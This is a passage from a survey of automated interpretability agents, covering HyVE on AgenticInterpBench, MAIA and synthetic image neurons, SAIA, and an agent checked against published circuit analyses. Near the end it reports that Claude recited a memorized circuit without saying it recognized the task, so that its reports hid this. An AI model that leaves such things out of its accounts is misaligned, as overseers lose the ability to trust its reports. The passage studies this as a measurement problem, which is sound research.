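where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the total weight of the candidates that return *y*, and the sum runs over all the outputs they predict. Suppose two equally likely candidates remain for a string function, one that reverses the word and one that also turns "a" into "b". They agree on "house", so testing that word yields nothing. They differ on "apple", so testing it yields one bit of information and settles the matter. The algorithm discards every candidate that the real output contradicts, and stops when a group of candidates that behave alike has more than half the weight.

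Five of the six small open models did better with this algorithm than when they chose inputs themselves. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11.3% to 33.2%, while Ministral-8B got worse. Choosing inputs at random within the same procedure gave similar accuracy but took more rounds, so much of the gain may come from keeping several hypotheses and rejecting any that conflict with the data. Checking hypotheses this way would have ruled out GPT-4's code for the tanh function, but it cannot help when the model never proposes the right program. Chan and Cotterell also found that the models were often too confident in a wrong program.

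### Explaining circuits from the inside

In all these tests, the interpreter sees only inputs and outputs. AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, lets an agent examine the network's internals. Its 84 small circuits come from the purpose-built transformers of InterpBench. The agent is told which components make up each circuit and must explain what each one does. The circuits contain 163 components in total: 43 attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, and 120 MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process each position separately.

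One network, for example, reads a sequence of letters and returns, at each position, the fraction so far that are "x". An MLP in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in its second layer averages the marks. The benchmark's agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), examined the MLP in three steps:

1. **Observe.** HyVE wrote and ran code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was very different from the others, which were nearly identical to one another.
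2. **Hypothesize.** It proposed that the MLP detects "x".
3. **Validate.** It replaced the MLP's output for "x" with the output for another letter, and then did the reverse. Each swap changed the network's answer almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times per component. It then gives each component one of five role tags, writes a short description of it and states the task of the whole circuit. The team ran HyVE with four language models from 2025 and 2026:

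| Model | Role tags | Component descriptions | Circuit's task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive when compared with simple guessing. The tag "mapper", for a component that transforms each input separately, is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 0.44. HyVE also has access to each component's type (MLP or attention head), and the two types never share a tag in this benchmark. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" (a component that summarizes several positions) for every attention head would score 0.64, which is close to Qwen's score.

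The task scores are also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because HyVE receives five examples of the network's inputs and outputs and may work out the task from those. The team compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same Claude model, on 31 of the circuits. Both got a task score of 0.767. Claude Code tested a component by altering it on only 15 of the circuits, and on four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

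The component descriptions are therefore the most informative score, and the best model reached only 0.59, with half credit for partly correct answers. One such answer, about the attention head in the "x" network, got the general behavior right and a detail wrong, as also happened on FIND. HyVE correctly said that the head computes a running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to positions containing "x". It actually attends equally to all earlier positions. HyVE had planned to test its hypothesis by replacing the head's output with an average value, which can show that the head matters but can't distinguish between these two mechanisms.

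Most failures came during validation. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were less conclusive. The ranking of the test plans is tentative because the two human graders often disagreed about the plans. Removing the validation stage lowered the task score by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen.

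The team also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. The reference answers came from the team's experiments on the network rather than from its design. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for one that helped to produce it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that success on purpose-built circuits may not carry over to trained networks.

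## The MAIA agent, synthetic image neurons and tests on trained networks

FIND's agents investigated stand-ins for neurons. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), written by four of FIND's authors and three colleagues, introduced MAIA, an agent that describes real neurons in networks that process images. MAIA keeps FIND's loop of hypothesis, experiment and revision. As in FIND, the team also tested the agent on systems built to have known descriptions.

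The new parts are vision and a set of tools. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and it writes short Python programs that call on other software:

- A search tool finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most in part of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and highlights the region responsible. These are the neuron's exemplars.
- An image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, makes pictures from text prompts.
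- An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes one thing in a picture.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes images without having seen MAIA's hypotheses, as a precaution against confirmation bias.

Editing images lets MAIA run tests that exemplars can't provide. If a neuron fires on a picture of a dog standing on grass, either the dog or the grass could be responsible. MAIA can replace the dog with a cat, keep the grass and compare the two activations. It can also try combinations that photo collections are unlikely to contain, as in one experiment where it added antelope horns to a horse.

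### Synthetic neurons with known answers

For the known-answer test, the team made 85 synthetic neurons, which are image detectors built to respond to a stated concept. Each uses two existing models, Grounding DINO to find objects that match a text prompt and SAM to trace their outlines. The synthetic neuron returns the image with the object highlighted and uses Grounding DINO's confidence as its activation.

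About half of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The rest respond to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. The last two kinds are harder to describe from exemplars. If the detector gives trains higher confidence scores than trucks, the top 15 images may all show trains. Similarly, images of dogs on leashes don't show how the neuron responds to a dog without a leash.

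The known answers depend on the detector, so the team checked by hand that it could find every concept reliably. This requirement excludes some things that real neurons do. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* gives the examples of detecting edges and responding to a visual pattern shared by unlike objects, such as bicycle spokes and flower petals.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the true label and two candidate descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. For the label "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, even though the concepts came from the human annotations collected to train MILAN.

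Eight interpretability researchers also described about 21 of the 85 synthetic neurons, using MAIA's tools. Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53% of trials. Ten judges made each comparison, for a total of roughly 210 judgments. If the two sets of descriptions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Judges preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83% of trials, a wider margin than MAIA's over MILAN, though on fewer neurons.

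These percentages measure preferences between two descriptions, and the preferred one can still be wrong, so they don't show how often MAIA was right. The team reported no equivalent of FIND's success rate for the 85 neurons.

### Predicting activations in trained networks

The team then ran MAIA on 300 neurons, 100 from each of three trained networks. ResNet-152 is an image classifier, DINO learned from images without labels (and is a different model from Grounding DINO), and CLIP learned to match images with text. Nobody knows the correct descriptions of these neurons, so Shaham and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted activations on new images:

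1. GPT-4 receives the labels that MAIA, MILAN and a human expert gave to a neuron. For each label it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven for unrelated, neutral images. If the label is "intricate masks", a positive prompt might be "a Venetian mask" and a neutral one "a red bus".
2. The 14 prompts for each of the three labels go into a shared pool of 42.
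3. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, turns the chosen prompts into pictures. The score is the neuron's average activation on the positive pictures, compared with its average on the neutral ones.

Sharing the prompt pool between methods can expose an incomplete label. Suppose a neuron responds to trains or dogs, and one method labels it "trains" while another finds both. The pool then includes the second method's dog prompts. If GPT-4 picks one of them as a poor fit for "trains", the neuron will fire on an image that should have been neutral.

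The table gives the average activation on positive pictures for two of the networks. It includes CLIP-Dissect, a 2022 method that uses CLIP to find the words that best match a neuron's activations across a set of images.

| Source of labels | ResNet-152 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 2.79 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on both, and also on DINO, by 1.93 to 1.03. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was very small. CLIP-Dissect also had lower averages on the neutral pictures for ResNet-152 and CLIP, so its gap between positive and neutral pictures was slightly larger than MAIA's. CLIP-Dissect makes a single pass and can label every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, whereas MAIA needs several rounds of programs and image generation for each neuron. These results give little reason to use an agent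 for plain labeling of many neurons. Shaham and colleagues reply that labeling is only part of what MAIA can do.

The experts labeled only a quarter of the neurons, so their averages aren't strictly comparable with the others. The experts were well ahead on ResNet-152. In DINO's highest-scoring layer, they averaged 8.64 and MAIA averaged 6.31.

Scores also varied widely between layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, positive pictures based on MAIA's labels averaged 7.10 and neutral ones 1.74. In the first block of CLIP, the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, so the labels had almost no predictive value. The experts did worse there, with 1.65 and 2.15. Early layers often respond to simple features such as edges and textures, which may be hard to isolate with an image prompt.

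A description can score well and still be wrong, because the pool contains only prompts based on the three methods' labels. If all three methods labeled the pets neuron from the earlier example "dog", no prompt would deliberately test cats, and all three labels could score well. Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure mainly distinguishes methods from one another, and that it is informative only if the methods suggest relevant prompts. Each label is also scored on only 14 of the 42 prompts, the ones that fit it best and least. This mostly leaves out the cases in between, where a label that is slightly too broad or too narrow would go wrong.

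### Whether the exemplars matter

Hand-picked exemplars helped GPT-4 a great deal on FIND. MAIA has to find its own exemplars by searching a dataset, and it often began with this search.

The team measured the value of the exemplars by removing tools, using the quarter of the neurons that the experts had labeled. These are the averages on positive pictures:

| Images available to MAIA | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
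|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars only | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Generated images only | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |

Neither version did as well overall as the full system, and the team concluded that MAIA works best when it starts with exemplars and then tests generated images. But MAIA coped better without exemplars than FIND's agents did. This may be because one generated image can test several concepts, such as the cars, people, windows and sky in a street scene, while a word like "car" tests only one.

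Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 gave averages of 4.64 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 on CLIP, but only 1.88 on DINO. Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of MAIA's tools limits it more than its ability to use them does. However, DALL-E 3 also generated the images used for scoring, which may have favored an agent that had experimented with images in the same style.

### Removing misleading features from a classifier

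One of MAIA's experiments tested whether its findings are useful in practice, which FIND does not measure. The team trained a small network, ResNet-18, to recognize four dog breeds in the Spawrious dataset. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against a particular background, such as a beach or snow. The pairings differ in the test pictures, so a network that relies on backgrounds makes mistakes.

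The team first used a statistical method to pick the 50 most informative neurons in the network's final layer. MAIA then investigated each one to decide whether it responded to a single breed regardless of the setting, and kept 22. The team trained a new classifier on those neurons alone, using the original, unbalanced pictures.

| Neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 0.731 |
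| Most informative | 50 | 0.779 |
| Chosen from the 50 by MAIA | 22 | 0.837 |
| Chosen from the 50 using MILAN's labels | 23 | 0.786 |
| Chosen from the 50 using GPT-4V's labels of exemplars | 23 | 0.690 |
| Chosen by the statistical method | 22 | 0.757 |

The statistical step raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.779, nearly half of the total gain, and MAIA's selection then raised it to 0.837. The comparison with 22 statistically chosen neurons shows that MAIA's improvement didn't come just from using fewer neurons. Given a small balanced set of pictures, the statistical method reached 0.865 with 22 neurons, so MAIA is most useful when no such set exists.

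GPT-4V scored low even though MAIA runs on the same model. MAIA's experiments probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. GPT-4V only captioned exemplars, and people then kept the neurons whose captions mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds. MAIA was told what to look for in its prompt, which *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* prints in full. The prompt listed the breeds and the five settings and included an instruction to reject a neuron if in doubt, but it did not specify which background went with which breed. MAIA also had an advantage it wouldn't have with most networks, because an earlier version of its image generator had produced the Spawrious pictures.

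### Where MAIA fails

Many of MAIA's errors come from its tools. The image editor sometimes removes the wrong object or alters too much of the picture, and the generator has trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. If MAIA doesn't detect the mistake, it attributes the activation to something that isn't in the picture.

MAIA also makes errors of its own. It sometimes draws conclusions from very few images, and it is prone to confirmation bias. In one case, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more than any exemplar had. MAIA gave the neuron a label specific to that picture and stopped without checking whether a more general label would fit. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they tell it to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments. A hypothesis ought to change when a picture that fits the label produces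 a low activation. Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision, and warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA fails to find it.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) later addressed this weakness in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, uses tools like MAIA's to find out what an image model relies on when it recognizes an object. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low. If the two sets of scores are too close, it starts another round of experiments.

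The team tested SAIA on 130 models with a built-in dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach in the background. Ten further models depended on two attributes. A MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model never found both. SAIA found both in four of the five models that required both together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops looking once it has found one attribute that works. Its self-check can miss this error too, since an explanation that names only one of two sufficient attributes will often predict the scores correctly.

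Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use MAIA more narrowly, to name image concepts. Their method builds image and text classifiers that base each decision on a small set of concepts, selected from the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. MAIA names the image concepts only after this selection, because running it on every feature would cost too much, while running it on a few dozen is affordable. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, and they list verifying MAIA's naming as an open problem.

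### Comparing an agent with published research

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues, who include three of FIND's authors, compared an agent's explanations of circuits in trained language models with published ones. They built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits from six published analyses, with 8 to 64 components each. Its tools could show which words an attention head attends to, translate a component's internal signals into likely next words, and replace a component's output with its output on another prompt.

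The agent investigated each component separately, in 4.5 rounds on average, and Claude then grouped the components by function. As the judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the functions in the published analysis. For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass.

The agent agreed with the published accounts fairly well, but no better overall than the one-pass baseline did. This resembles FIND's result for entity modules, where experiments added nothing once GPT-4 had good exemplars. The scoring may also have been too coarse to detect a difference. One of the six analyses has only two groups of components and two others have three, so the judge could often pick the right group from a vague description.

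The score also does not reward careful research. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent tested whether a head in this circuit also worked on sentences about a company and its client. The one-pass baseline could not run such a test, but it got the same score as the agent whenever their final answers matched.

The published answers may also be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more consistently on the sentences in the original study, but an agent that reported the irregularity would lose points for disagreeing with the label.

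Memorization is harder to deal with. Claude could recite one circuit, the Mary-and-John one, and GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of it. Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognized the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the problem. For another circuit, it guessed an account close to the published one without running any experiments.

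The team corrupted Claude's results to test whether it was using them. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version, giving the shuffled version a weight between 0 and 1. Accuracy hardly changed until this weight passed 0.7, then fell sharply, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below 0.7, Claude may still have detected the pattern despite the noise, or it may have compensated from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

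Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. For each pair of heads, the team swaps the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what information they pass on (OV). The distance between the heads is

*d* = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

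where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). For example, if *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the score is 0.5. A grouping's score is the average over all its heads and can range from −1 to 1.

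On the five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and its scores varied widely from run to run. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groupings on four of the tasks, but score and agreement were almost unrelated on the fifth. The measure could therefore help someone choose the best of several runs.

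Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it may separate heads that do the same job in different layers, because each head works on signals in the form its layer receives. It also scores the groups without using their descriptions, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly would get the same score even if it explained every group wrongly. Memorization also remains a problem, because an agent that recited the published groups for the Mary-and-John circuit would score 0.21, the same as the experts.
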